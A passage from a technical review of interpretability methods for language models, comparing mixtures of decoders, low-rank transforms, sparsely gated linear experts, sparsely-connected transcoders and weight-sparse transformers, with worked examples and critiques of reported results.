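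This is a limited test of what an expert means. The classifier receives the gate's score before TopK sets most scores to zero, so a unit's score can classify passages correctly even if the unit would never be active on them. The test also covers only the gate, so it doesn't show how an expert that detects sports articles perfectly would change the hidden vector once active.

In the steering test, the researchers strengthened one unit at a time. For a transcoder, they added 100 times the feature's decoder vector to the layer's output, and for an MxD, they added 100 times the expert's current output, W_nᵀz. They did this for the first 100 units of each network and generated ten continuations of "Let's talk about" per unit. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout then rated whether the ten texts shared a theme and whether they were fluent. MxDs and transcoders showed a similar trade-off between the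 two ratings.

The factor of 100 isn't comparable across the two designs. A decoder vector has a fixed length, whereas the size of an expert's output varies with z, so one network may have received a stronger intervention than the other. Oldfield and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute scores, because the evidence on language models as judges is mixed.

The two tests are some evidence that experts activate for recognisable reasons and influence the output. Unlike detection and fuzzing for transcoder features, they don't measure how accurately a sentence could describe an expert.

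### Could one expert copy the whole layer?

Oldfield and colleagues found that trained MxDs develop a "shared" expert, which performs a transformation common to nearly all tokens. They consider this useful because it frees the other K − 1 active experts to handle what is specific to each token. Designers of large mixture-of-experts language models add such experts deliberately.

In an MxD, however, a shared expert could do the entire job. Give E and D the same values as the original layer's two matrices, and use the same activation function. Let the shared expert's scaling vector be all ones, let its gate value be 1 on every token, and let the other experts' scaling vectors be zero. Then Cᵀa is all ones and

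MxD(x) = Dᵀz = MLP(x)

once we include the biases. The gate depends on x, but its value can stay nearly constant if it has a bias or if all inputs have a large component in common. K = 1 would then be enough for almost no error. The Jacobian would match too, since the MxD would be the original layer, so the copy would pass every test of faithfulness introduced so far. But it would explain nothing, because all the work would happen in the same polysemantic neurons as before.

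This worry also applies to a skip transcoder's linear map, but less strongly. The features still have to account for the nonlinear part of the layer, whereas the MxD's dense part can reproduce the whole layer.

Low replacement loss therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that a network with as many neurons as the original layer can learn to imitate it. The loss is evidence about the experts only if it rises when they can't vary.

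In an ablation, Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs without a shared expert, and performance dropped only slightly, so the good results don't require a single expert that is always active. They also report that few experts are dead (never active) and that the experts remain diverse, without collapsing into copies of the base decoder.

This is a reasonable reply to the simplest version of the doubt, but the MxD still uses the dense vector Dᵀz even without a shared expert. Suppose 32 different experts are active on every token, each with a scaling vector of all ones, and their gate values always add up to 1. Cᵀa is again all ones, whichever 32 experts the gate selects, and the MxD again copies the layer. Real experts vary more than this, but if their scaling vectors share a large common part and differ only slightly, the common part could still produce most of the output while the small differences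 make the experts look diverse.

The second ablation changes the activation function of the hidden neurons. MxDs with GELU or gated neurons, like those of the original models, were much more accurate than MxDs with ReLU. This fits the suspicion that the dense part does most of the computation, since the activation function should matter less if the experts did most of it. A more favourable reading is that an MxD that needs the right kind of neuron may be computing its output in much the same way as the original layer. That would be evidence that the MxD is faithful, but also evidence against the experts as an explanation.

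A direct test would be to replace the gate with a fixed vector, the average of Cᵀa over many tokens. This would turn the MxD into an ordinary MLP layer with no experts to choose from. If the model's loss barely changes, the experts contribute almost nothing, whereas a rise to a transcoder's level or beyond would mean they matter a great deal. One could also train a plain MLP of the original size on the same 480 million tokens and measure how much lower the MxD's error is. The near-constant loss across K makes a small effect seem more likely, though a few well-chosen experts could still do something important.

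### Low-rank transforms against shared weights

With a limited number of parameters, a MOLT has fewer units, each with its own weights, while an MxD has many units that share most of their weights. The units compare as follows for a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

| Unit | Its own parameters | Highest rank | What its linear map reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | 1,536 | 1 | the layer's input x |
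| MOLT transform of rank 32 | 49,920 | 32 | the layer's input x |
| MxD expert | 1,536 | 768 | the hidden vector z |

A Mixture of Decoders layer gets 21,490 experts from 37.7 million parameters, which would be enough for only about 760 transforms of rank 32. With more experts, each can specialise more narrowly, and none is limited to a few output directions.

Sharing weights makes a single expert harder to describe. An entry in its scaling vector c_n has meaning only in relation to D and to the other experts' entries, because we could double a column of D and halve the matching entry of every c_n without changing what the layer computes. The scaling also acts on single coordinates of the residual stream, while features usually lie along directions that involve many coordinates. To strengthen one feature, an expert has to scale all the coordinates that the feature uses, which affects every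 other feature that uses them.

An MxD expert is also linear only in z. A MOLT becomes a linear map once we hold its activations fixed, but in an MxD with a fixed gate, the path between two features still runs through thousands of neurons. This problem led Dunefsky and colleagues to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder. An attribution graph of an MxD could show which experts were active, but it would have to treat the neurons much as it would in the original model.

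Scaling the rows of D instead of its columns might produce experts that are easier to describe, because each number would strengthen or weaken one hidden neuron, although the neurons would still be polysemantic. An older fine-tuning method, MoV (mixture of vectors), has this form. It would take 3,072 numbers per expert in GPT-2 instead of 768, and Oldfield and colleagues rejected it because it allows fewer experts for the same number of parameters.

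Lindsey and colleagues learned of MxDs when they published their own update, and they weren't confident about the advantages of either design. They suspected that low rank makes transforms more interpretable, but no one seems to have directly compared how well people can describe the two designs' units, or their replacement loss on the same model.

The nearest evidence is an experiment with a different kind of low-rank expert, taken from Oldfield's earlier *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, which used them mainly to obtain specialised experts in vision models. Oldfield and colleagues trained mixtures of these experts to replace MLP layers, with the same dense z, the same kind of gate and K = 32. They varied the rank R and adjusted the number of experts to keep the total size constant. The mixtures did well when R was close to the dimension of the residual stream and notably worse when it was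 lower. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the most faithful replacements need full rank.

This conclusion may not carry over to MOLTs. The low-rank mixture computes

W·((C′a) * (D′z))

where W has R columns, and C′ and D′ are the matching smaller matrices. All experts share W, so every output on every token lies in the same R-dimensional subspace. With R = 384 in GPT-2, half of the residual stream's dimensions would be permanently out of reach. In a MOLT each transform has its own output matrix, so thousands of low-rank transforms can together write in every direction. The experiment can't separate the effect of low-rank experts from the effect of a low-rank layer.

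These reduced-rank mixtures still had far lower replacement loss than transcoders. They share the dense hidden vector with MxDs but lack full-rank experts, so much of the MxD's advantage over transcoders probably comes from the dense vector, for which nobody has a description.

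## Feedforward layers trained as sparsely gated linear neurons

Transcoders, MOLTs and MxDs all imitate an existing MLP layer. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) instead builds the sparse layer into the model before training. Its design, sgatlin, replaces every MLP (or feedforward) layer with a very large pool of single neurons and a gate that picks a few of them for each token. Because there is no earlier layer to match, there is no reconstruction error or replacement loss, and the new layer can't reproduce an original layer's outputs through a different mechanism, though people still have to be able to describe its units.

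### How the layer works

Each neuron i has an input vector r_i and an output vector w_i. The gate gives it a weight g_i, which is zero for nearly all neurons. With A for the set of active neurons, the layer computes

f(x) = Σ_{i in A} g_i · (r_i·x) · w_i

Each active neuron takes the dot product of the layer's input with r_i, multiplies it by the gating weight and writes the result along w_i. There is no ReLU or similar function in between, so we can move x out of the sum:

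f(x) = (Σ_{i in A} g_i w_i r_iᵀ) x

Each term in the brackets is a rank-1 matrix, so once the gating weights are fixed, the layer is a single matrix whose rank is at most the number of active neurons. Schug calls this matrix a feedforward circuit, and the gating weights fully determine it.

For example, take the input (1, 2) and two active neurons. One has gating weight 2, input vector (1, 1) and output vector (1, 0). Its dot product is 3, so it contributes (6, 0). The other has gating weight 1, input vector (1, −1) and output vector (1, 3). Its dot product is −1, so it contributes (−1, −3). The total is (5, −3). Multiplying the input by the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (3, −3) gives the same result.

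Schug divides each layer's neurons into 16 channels. For each token, the gate selects eight neurons from each channel, so 128 neurons per layer are active. Under the paper's scaling rule, a model with about 4 billion parameters has 14 layers of 160,000 neurons each, so fewer than one neuron in a thousand is active.

### Searching the pool

If each of the 160,000 neurons had its own key, comparing every key with the input would take 160,000 dot products per token in every layer. The gate avoids this with product keys, which *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles et al., 2019) introduced for a different kind of layer.

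The gate first compresses the input to 128 numbers, then uses them to compute two lists of 100 scores for each channel. The channel's 10,000 neurons form a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, and a neuron's score is its row's score plus its column's score. To find the best eight neurons, the gate takes the best eight rows and the best eight columns and compares only the 64 neurons where they cross. A neuron outside the best eight rows scores lower than eight others in its column, and likewise for columns, so the best eight neurons are always among these 64. The search takes 16 × 200 = 3,200 dot products, fifty times fewer than before. The gate then uses the selected neurons' scores directly as gating weights.

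The grid also restricts which neurons can be active together. Suppose the neurons at row 1, column 1 and at row 2, column 2 are both active. The neurons at row 1, column 2 and at row 2, column 1 have the same combined score as that pair, so one or both of them must score at least as high as the weaker member of the pair. Ties aside, any neuron that does is active too. Consistent with this, Schug found that neurons with a shared row or column tend to be active together. Some of the grouping among neurons therefore comes from the search method, regardless of what the model has learned about language.

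### Why the neurons are linear

The closest earlier design is PEER, which Xu Owen He introduced in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024). It also uses product keys to pick single neurons from a large pool, but each neuron has an activation function, the channels share one pool, and a softmax rescales the selected neurons' scores. Schug gives each channel its own neurons and removes both the activation function and the softmax.

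In Schug's ablations, removing the activation function consistently improved the model's predictions. The network still has the nonlinearity it needs, because the gate supplies it. One possible reason for the improvement is that linear neurons always contribute something to the output, while a ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its dot product is negative. If that happened to half of the 128 chosen neurons, only 64 would contribute.

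Linearity also makes the layer easier to analyse. If we hold the gating weights, attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for one prompt, the model up to the final softmax becomes a linear map plus a constant. An attribution graph could therefore trace influence through the model's own neurons, without error nodes for the MLP layers. The connection between an early neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input vector is a fixed number, like a transcoder's virtual weight.

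Ordinary gated MLPs share part of this advantage. Oldfield and colleagues describe the gated hidden layer as a mixture of rank-1 experts, and *From Experts to Sub-experts* (2026) shows that this description extends to the layer's full output for the gated networks used as experts in many models. A dense gated layer therefore also becomes linear when we hold its gate fixed, but we have to read thousands of terms on every token, compared with 128 for sgatlin.

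Linear neurons are also harder to describe because, without an activation function, a neuron can write its output vector with either sign, depending on the sign of its dot product. The same neuron might promote a word on one token and suppress it on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a gated neuron as two units for this reason, and by the same rule 128 active linear neurons come from a pool of 320,000 units.

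### The equal-compute comparison

A sparse layer built into a model is of little use if it makes the model much worse. Schug compared sgatlin with plain MLPs, SwiGLU layers, PEER and an ordinary mixture of experts with 16 experts, two active per token. The models were trained on text from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of 627 billion tokens. For each of four compute budgets, Schug trained models of several sizes, using less text for the larger ones. The largest model had about 4 billion parameters. Schug compared the models by their perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) on held-out text, where lower is better.

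Schug plots the perplexities without giving their values. In the abstract and on the project page, *Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts*, Schug reports that sgatlin improves perplexity across budgets, though the page also includes the more cautious claim that it "performs competitively". PEER's published results give some idea of the gains possible with such designs. At the smaller of two budgets, perplexity on web text was 23.8 for a dense model, 21.4 with an ordinary mixture of experts and 20.6 with PEER. But Xu Owen He replaced only the middle MLP layer, whereas Schug replaced all of them.

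The comparison seems reasonably fair to the dense layers. Schug chose the learning rate and two other training settings on a small SwiGLU model, which should favour SwiGLU, if anything. The mixture of experts is a weaker baseline, because it activates an eighth of its experts, while many recent models use smaller experts and activate a smaller fraction of them.

At equal compute, the designs also differ greatly in size. In the 4-billion-parameter model, each sgatlin layer needs about 0.52 million multiplications per token for the gate and 0.23 million for the active neurons. The SwiGLU layer that Schug would use at the same width needs 6.2 million, about eight times the sgatlin total, but the sgatlin layer stores 46 times as many parameters as the SwiGLU layer. The saved compute can go into more training text or a larger model.

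Fewer multiplications don't guarantee faster training. Current chips are built for dense matrix multiplication, and Schug warns that the comparison doesn't translate directly into running time. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) describes a related layer that also uses product keys as light on compute but heavy on memory. Fetching different neurons for every token could use up much of the time saved by doing fewer multiplications.

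### Do the circuits form meaningful clusters?

For the case study, Schug trained a much smaller model, with four layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Over 128 random passages, the gate activated 97% to 99% of the neurons in each layer at least once.

Schug then collected the gating weights for the 100 most frequent tokens in 128 unseen stories and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. Names such as Lily and Timmy formed clusters, with pronouns nearby. The meanings of the input tokens only partly explained the clusters.

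This result is weaker than it looks, because the gate reads the residual stream. If "Lily" and "Timmy" already have similar vectors there, even a gate that has learned nothing useful will tend to give them similar weights. A commenter on *Research Log*, a forum post about sparse experts, described this problem in other designs, where the individual experts at first seemed to specialise only in patterns that k-means, a simple method for grouping vectors, could also find in the residual stream. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) also cites studies that link the choice of experts to token identity and the geometry of the model's internal vectors. Showing that sgatlin's circuits add something would require clustering the residual stream vectors as well and finding structure in the gating weights that is missing from those clusters.

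In another test, Schug took a new sentence about a big dog named Max and, for each token, looked up the ten reference tokens with the most similar gating weights in the third layer. The neighbours of "dog" included other dogs, a bunny, several cats and a mouse, but also a robot. At nearly all of these tokens, the model's top prediction for the next word was "named". The circuit might therefore represent animals, or characters whom the story is about to name.

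For "big", the four nearest neighbours were at distance zero, up to rounding error. In all four, the text before "big" is "time, there was a", presumably after "Once upon". A left-to-right model must produce identical gating weights after identical text, so these matches provide no information about the circuit. For the rarer word "wore", the nearest neighbour was at a distance of 0.43, in a passage about a glass of milk. So looking up neighbours works best where the reference stories contain something very similar.

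The neighbours also describe whole circuits of 128 neurons, while a transcoder's descriptions apply to single features. Comparing the two designs would require detection or fuzzing scores for individual neurons, which Schug does not give.

Results from a later design suggest that sparse gating alone may not make a model easier to describe. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) pretrained 19-layer models with 768 tiny experts per layer, 38 of them active on each token. Each expert writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. A language model described what each coordinate responds to and tested the description on new passages, with a correction for descriptions that fit other coordinates equally well. The average score was 0.523, against 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for an ordinary mixture with the same number of experts, whose experts could each write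 to every coordinate. Sgatlin's neurons can also write to every coordinate, but the result may not carry over to them because the scores concern output coordinates, not neurons, and come from one trained model of each kind.

### Swapping circuits to change a fact

Schug also tested whether the circuits affect what the model recalls, using pairs of nouns and adjectives that often occur together in the stories, as in "The turtle was slow". Each noun had a different adjective. Schug gave the model a prompt such as "The turtle was" and replaced some of the gating weights with those from a prompt about another noun. The neurons still received the turtle prompt's residual stream, but a different set of them processed it.

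To measure the effect, let m be the model's score for the original adjective minus its score for the other noun's adjective. The normalised indirect effect is

(m after the swap − m originally) / (m for the other prompt − m originally)

If m is 4 for the original prompt, −4 for the other prompt and 2 after the swap, the effect is (2 − 4)/(−4 − 4) = 0.25. An effect of 1 would mean that the swap changed m to its value for the other prompt.

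The effects were moderate. Swapping had more influence at the noun than at the last word before the prediction, and far more in all layers at once than in any single layer. Schug takes this to mean that the model retrieves the associated fact as soon as it processes the noun, with several layers contributing. The effects might be only moderate because other parts of the model, such as the token embeddings, also hold some of these facts.

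This is evidence that the gating weights matter, which the clusters can't show, but it doesn't establish that the chosen neurons store the fact. The gate at "turtle" depends on the word "turtle", so swapping it also passes on information about which noun the other prompt contained, and later layers could use that to find the adjective. The last word, "was", is the same in both prompts, so a smaller effect there would be expected anyway. Swapping the neurons' inputs while keeping the gating weights would show how much of the effect is specific to the gate.

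### Explaining the gate

A feedforward circuit is linear only while the gate stays fixed, and the gate depends on the same input as the neurons. Suppose a neuron has a gating weight of 2 and a dot product of 3, so it writes 6 times its output vector. If a small change in the input raises both numbers by 0.1, the neuron writes 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51 times the vector. An analysis that holds the gate fixed predicts 2 × 3.1 = 6.2, which misses about 60% of the change.

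The gate can also switch neurons on and off. A neuron that moves from ninth to eighth place in its channel suddenly starts contributing, with about the same gating weight as the neuron it displaces. To explain why it is active, we need to know its own score and why 9,992 others in the channel scored lower. TopK transcoders have the same difficulty, but a single encoder vector determines both whether a transcoder feature is active and how strongly. An sgatlin neuron takes longer to describe because it has separate directions for its gate and its input.

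As long as the choice of neurons doesn't change, each gating weight is a linear function of the layer's input. We could therefore trace which earlier neurons raised or lowered it, much as Lindsey and colleagues suggest for the activations of MOLT transforms. Nobody appears to have tried this on sgatlin.

The design also doesn't help developers understand models they have already trained. A developer can fit a transcoder to a layer of an existing model, but would have to repeat pretraining to get sgatlin layers, and the result would be a different model. Schug's longest training run took about 12 hours on eight H200 graphics cards, so trying the idea at this scale is affordable. Pretraining a frontier model again is too expensive unless its developer was going to train a new one anyway and believes that the gain in perplexity will persist at that size. Models with mostly zero weights have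 the same limitation.

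## Transcoders whose features depend on only a few earlier features

Only a few transcoder features are active on each token, but nearly every feature is connected to nearly every earlier one. A full list of what activates a feature could therefore have thousands of items. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) tries to shorten this list by training transcoders in which each feature depends on a small, fixed set of earlier features.

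### Virtual weights and interference

The virtual weight from an earlier feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. It is the amount the earlier feature adds to the later one's input per unit of activation. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and three early features wrote to it, with decoder vectors (1, 0) for "France", (0, 1) for "cooking" and (0.6, 0.8) for "semicolon". If a later "Paris" feature has the encoder vector (1, 0), its virtual weights are 1 from "France", 0 from "cooking" and 0.6 from "semicolon".

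Semicolons have nothing to do with Paris. The two features are connected because three directions can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. A connection like this, which results from features sharing dimensions and doesn't help the model, is called an interference weight. It may do little harm. If the "Paris" feature needs an input above 1.5 to become active, and the "semicolon" feature's activation never exceeds 2, a semicolon alone adds at most 1.2, which is too little to activate the "Paris" feature.

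Real models have far more dimensions but also far more features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative. With a million earlier features, a later feature would have a million connections of about this size. If 400 of those features were active at a strength of 1, their random contributions would typically sum to about √400 × 0.016, or 0.3, positive or negative.

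According to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), Anthropic studied attribution graphs, which show only the features active on one prompt, mainly to avoid interference weights. But anyone who wants to read a model's general rules from its weights, without first choosing a prompt, has to deal with interference weights.

In their informal note, Olah and colleagues trained a network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. This gives 10,000 virtual weights, but only 100 are needed for the task, one from each feature to itself. They then trained a second copy from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

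Ignoring small weights works fairly well in this network but fails in a second one, which has 128 features in 16 dimensions and has to compute a mixture of its inputs. There the useful weights and the interference weights overlap in size, so no cut-off can separate them. A more principled test is to remove each weight and see whether the model's loss rises, but the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features.

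Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied this test to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer and wrote out the 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the next-token predictions favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse.

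Many virtual weights have little effect on the model's output. Deleting the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still 50 million weights, 17 times the model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, the predictions became much worse. They suspect that no better way of choosing weights would help much, and that the model needs to be broken down into different units before its connections can be sparse.

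They kept the transcoder's features fixed while deleting connections. Drori trains the features and connections together, so the features can in principle adapt to having few connections.

### Two modes with the same weights

At each layer, Drori trains a CLT for the MLP layer and an SAE for the attention layer's output, and calls both "dictionaries". They can run in two modes.

In the ordinary mode, each dictionary reads the model's real activations, as any transcoder or SAE does. In the sparse mode, it computes its features from the features of earlier dictionaries:

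F_d = S(Σ_u (M_ud * V_ud) F_u)

F_u and F_d are the feature activations of an earlier and a later dictionary, V_ud is the matrix of virtual weights between them, and S keeps the k largest results. The mask M_ud has the same shape as V_ud and contains only ones and zeros. The symbol * multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The formula leaves out biases. If "France" has an activation of 2 and "semicolon" an activation of 1, the "Paris" feature's input is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 without a mask. A mask that removes the semicolon connection lowers it to 2.

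The masks are the same on every token, so two features are either always connected or never connected. On any particular token, only the connected features that are active contribute, so the list of causes is even shorter.

A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its virtual weight to a later feature has to include everything it has written before the later feature reads. Connections into the attention SAEs are more complicated because attention carries information from other tokens. If we hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, attention is linear, and we can calculate a virtual weight for each attention head. Drori takes the patterns and scales from the original model, so his replacement computes nearly everything else itself but doesn't explain why the model attends where it does.

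He also leaves the residual stream at the start of the model unmasked, so the token's initial vector feeds directly into every later feature. A complete list of a feature's causes would therefore have to include its connections to other features and the effect of each word in the vocabulary.

### How the masks are learned

Ordinary gradient descent can't train a mask of ones and zeros, because a small change to a parameter usually leaves the mask unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Drori uses a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. Each mask entry has a trainable number between 0 and 1. The forward pass rounds this number, so 0.7 counts as a full connection and 0.3 as none, and the backward pass ignores the rounding. A penalty lowers all these numbers, while training to reduce the reconstruction error raises the ones that the features need. A connection disappears when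 its number falls below 0.5.

The full training loss has four terms:

L = α₁·L_ordinary + α₂·L_sparse + α₃·L_faithful + α₄·L_mask

The first two are the reconstruction errors in the two modes. The third keeps the sparse mode close to the ordinary one, and the fourth is the penalty on the masks.

Training keeps the ordinary mode because the sparse mode has two problems when used alone. Each layer passes its errors on to the next, so early in training the later layers would receive mostly noise. The sparse mode is also almost a separate model, which could compute the right outputs in a different way from the original. In the ordinary mode, each dictionary has only one hidden layer and reads the real activations, which Drori expects to prevent major deviations from the original computation. This protection is incomplete, since the CLTs that Lange and colleagues trained also read real activations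 but still skipped a step of the computation.

### Results on Pythia-70M

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each dictionary had 4,096 features, and he trained on 200 million tokens. He varied the mask penalty to produce versions with different median numbers of connections per feature.

The fraction of variance unexplained fell as the number of connections rose. But even with no connections removed, it stayed well above that of ordinary SAEs and CLTs, because errors accumulate from layer to layer in the sparse mode. Many features also died. About as many died in the ordinary mode as in dictionaries trained without any of the new parts, so sparse connections are probably not the main cause. More died in the sparse mode, and Drori thinks that mode may have a second problem.

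To see what the connections look like, he took a version with about 100 connections per feature and examined the first three live features of four dictionaries, without selecting for readability. One feature in a layer-2 CLT responds to biographies, especially passages about education. It connects back to features for words such as "university" and "faculty", and for the openings of encyclopedia-style articles. An attention feature for news about companies and countries connects to features for business terms, country names and news outlets.

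Other connections make less sense. A feature for two or three of an object, as in "three apples", is strongly connected to one for prefixes such as "multi-" and "twin-", which is a related but different concept. A feature for tokens that follow a "y" is strongly connected to one for tokens that follow words like "digital" and "visual". One of the features had no discernible pattern.

One layer-2 attention feature responds to capitalised words after "of". It has 169 connections out of roughly 16,000 possible ones, and most of them lead to features that respond to "of" in different contexts. The method removed about 99% of the possible connections, but the remaining list is still far longer than the explanation we would like, which is a single connection from a single "of" feature.

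Merging these features could replace 169 connections with one, but the mask penalty encourages this only indirectly because it acts only on the masks. The reconstruction terms can also favour many narrow features, for the same reasons as in any SAE. Drori suggests Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features so that broad features remain alongside narrow ones.

An argument by Lucius Bushnaq, which Drori cites, suggests a more basic difficulty. A model may use both a broad direction such as "animal" and a narrow one such as "elephant". If a dictionary has a feature for each and both are active on the word "elephant", their sum includes the animal part twice, which makes reconstruction worse. A person could group the narrow features by hand afterwards, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their attribution graphs, but training wouldn't have found that shorter list.

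Drori doubts that the connections give much more insight than the largest virtual weights between ordinary SAEs would, though he didn't check. He expects clear gains only for features with fewer than 20 connections.

### Exact zeros and what they cost

Drori prefers exact zeros to the small entries of Jacobian SAEs because two features are then either connected or not, and nobody has to choose a threshold. In the sparse mode, a feature's input is also exactly the sum of its listed contributions, with no linear approximation. Because his connections don't vary with the token, they could describe the network as a whole.

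Another advantage of a learned mask is that it can keep connections that suppress a feature. Suppose a feature for Spanish text suppresses one for English spelling. The two are never active together, so a filter that keeps only connections between features that are active together would delete this one. A learned mask can keep it because, without it, the English feature would become active in Spanish text and raise the reconstruction error.

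However, the zeros are exact only in the replacement. The original model still has any connections the mask removes, and the high reconstruction error suggests that some of them may matter. Links between Jacobian SAE features at least come from the original layer's response.

Memory use is the biggest practical drawback. A mask between two dictionaries of 4,096 features each has 16.8 million entries. The six layers of Pythia-70M give 60 pairs of an earlier and a later dictionary, so a model with 70 million parameters needs about a billion mask entries. The 10 million features of Anthropic's largest CLT for its 18-layer model would form up to 50 trillion pairs.

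Drori proposes first training without masks, then using statistics on which features are active together to pick perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature. This would make the masks small enough to store, but it could discard the suppressing connections that the learned masks were supposed to keep.

The virtual weights also take up memory. In a comment on his own post, Drori notes that only the k active earlier features contribute on each token. If the ordinary mode has already determined which k later features are active, the sparse mode needs only k² virtual weights per token. With 16 active features, that is 256 instead of 16.8 million.

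The drawback is that the sparse mode no longer determines which features are active. The list of causes could explain how strongly the "Paris" feature is active, but not why it is active when thousands of others are not. As a compromise, Drori proposes using the ordinary mode to shortlist the 100·k most promising later features and the sparse mode to select from that list. This takes 25,600 virtual weights per token for each pair of dictionaries, which is still very few.

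### Measuring sparse connections with SCALAR

Drori's count of connections works only for dictionaries with masks, but the SCALAR benchmark, which Fillingham and colleagues used to test Jacobian SAEs, works for any pair of SAEs.

To rank the links, it raises the earlier features from zero to their actual values in five steps and adds up the effect on each later feature. This captures larger changes than a single slope does. The absolute score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against the number of links kept, and lower is better. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible links.

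Both scores can mislead. Adding 512 dead features to a later SAE with 512 features doesn't change the curve, but it doubles the number of possible links and so halves the relative score. The absolute score can be low for two tiny SAEs even if every feature in one is linked to every feature in the other, because there are few possible links between them.

Besides ordinary TopK SAEs and Jacobian SAEs, Fillingham and colleagues tested their own design, Staircase SAEs. Separately trained SAEs may represent the same concept differently at each layer, for example as one feature at one layer and five at another, which creates links between features that reflect only this mismatch. At each layer, a Staircase SAE reuses all the features of earlier layers and adds a block of new ones. A concept that merely passes along the residual stream can then keep the same feature across layers.

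The layers share encoder and decoder vectors but have separate biases, so each layer can switch off the features it doesn't need. The extra biases add only about 1.5% more parameters. At any given layer, 55% to 75% of the active features came from earlier blocks. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each kind from GPT-2 small, people preferred the ordinary ones 348 times and the Staircase ones 342 times.

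The published totals for the four-layer toy model appear to contain a mistake. Some layers' scores are in units of 10,000 and others in units of 100,000, but the totals match a sum of the printed numbers that ignores this difference. The table gives the improvement over ordinary TopK SAEs, both as published and after converting the scores to the same unit. Negative numbers mean the new design did worse.

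| Design and location | Absolute, published | Absolute, corrected | Relative, published | Relative, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian SAEs, MLP layer, toy model | 8.5% | 1% | 8.5% | 1% |
| Staircase SAEs, MLP block, toy model | 19% | 3% | 60% | 52% |
| Staircase SAEs, whole transformer block, toy model | −29% | −64% | 63% | 72% |
| Staircase SAEs, MLP block, GPT-2 small | −23% | −23% | 39% | 39% |

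Neither design clearly beats ordinary SAEs on the absolute score. The large relative gains come mostly from dividing by the number of possible links. Around an MLP block, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible links as an ordinary pair, so its relative score would improve by 50% even if its curve were identical. On GPT-2 small it improved by less than that. Across whole transformer blocks, the number of possible links is 2 to 20 times as large. The absolute score seems the better guide here, because someone reading a circuit cares how many links it has, not what share of the possible links they are.

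Even the absolute score is little help in judging short lists, because it depends mostly on what happens with far more links than anyone would want to read. In the toy model, 20 links for each of the 512 later features would make about 10,000 links, or 4% of the range the area covers.

The GPT-2 test comes closer, because it stops at a million links, or about 40 for each feature of an ordinary SAE. Over that range, the average KL divergence for ordinary SAEs was between 6 and 8 nats, depending on the layer. Guessing uniformly among all of GPT-2's tokens would give 10.8 at most, so the predictions were poor over much of the range. The test used only three prompts, and the SAEs' training did not encourage few links. Still, the result suggests that features won't depend on only a few earlier features unless training encourages it.

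Fillingham and colleagues left transcoders out of their comparison, so nobody has measured whether Drori's masks do better. Fewer connections could help with work like the blind case studies by Dunefsky and colleagues, who guessed what a feature does from its strongest connections and had to hope that thousands of weaker ones didn't matter. With only 20 connections per feature, they could have read them all. A description such as "biographies" would then come with a short list of causes, and anyone could check whether those causes account for the feature's activity on new text. Drori's transcoders are not yet that sparse, with 100 or more connections per feature.

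## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Drori's masks remove connections from a replacement and leave the original model unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead made the model itself sparse, training small language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The units to describe are then the model's own neurons and weights. As with sgatlin's work, this alone doesn't explain the models that people already use, so Gao and colleagues also try to connect a sparse model to an existing one with trained maps called bridges.

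### Sparse weights, activations and circuits

Gao distinguishes three terms in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, as in a transcoder. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others, which is the goal of Jacobian SAEs and Drori's masks. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, which implies circuit sparsity if we treat the model's neurons and residual stream coordinates as the features.

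Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons and a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. If only eight neurons are active on each token, we have few neurons to examine, but each still takes input from all 1,000 dimensions. If each neuron instead has only four nonzero input weights, we can list all its inputs, even though hundreds of neurons may be active at once.

Gao and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as dense because nearly all of their weights are nonzero, even though the models use only some of them on each token. By the same criterion, sgatlin is dense, because its neurons read from and write to every coordinate.

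Sparse activations can make neurons easier to describe, even when the weights are dense. The small model in *Sparse Transformer* has ordinary dense weights and 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, of which eight are active on each token. A language model described 100 of these neurons, then used the descriptions to sort new passages into active and inactive ones with 86.6% accuracy. The accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50%. On 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced the model's prediction almost fully. However, each circuit explains only one prompt, and its internal connections are as dense as those in an ordinary transformer.

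### Holding the weights at zero

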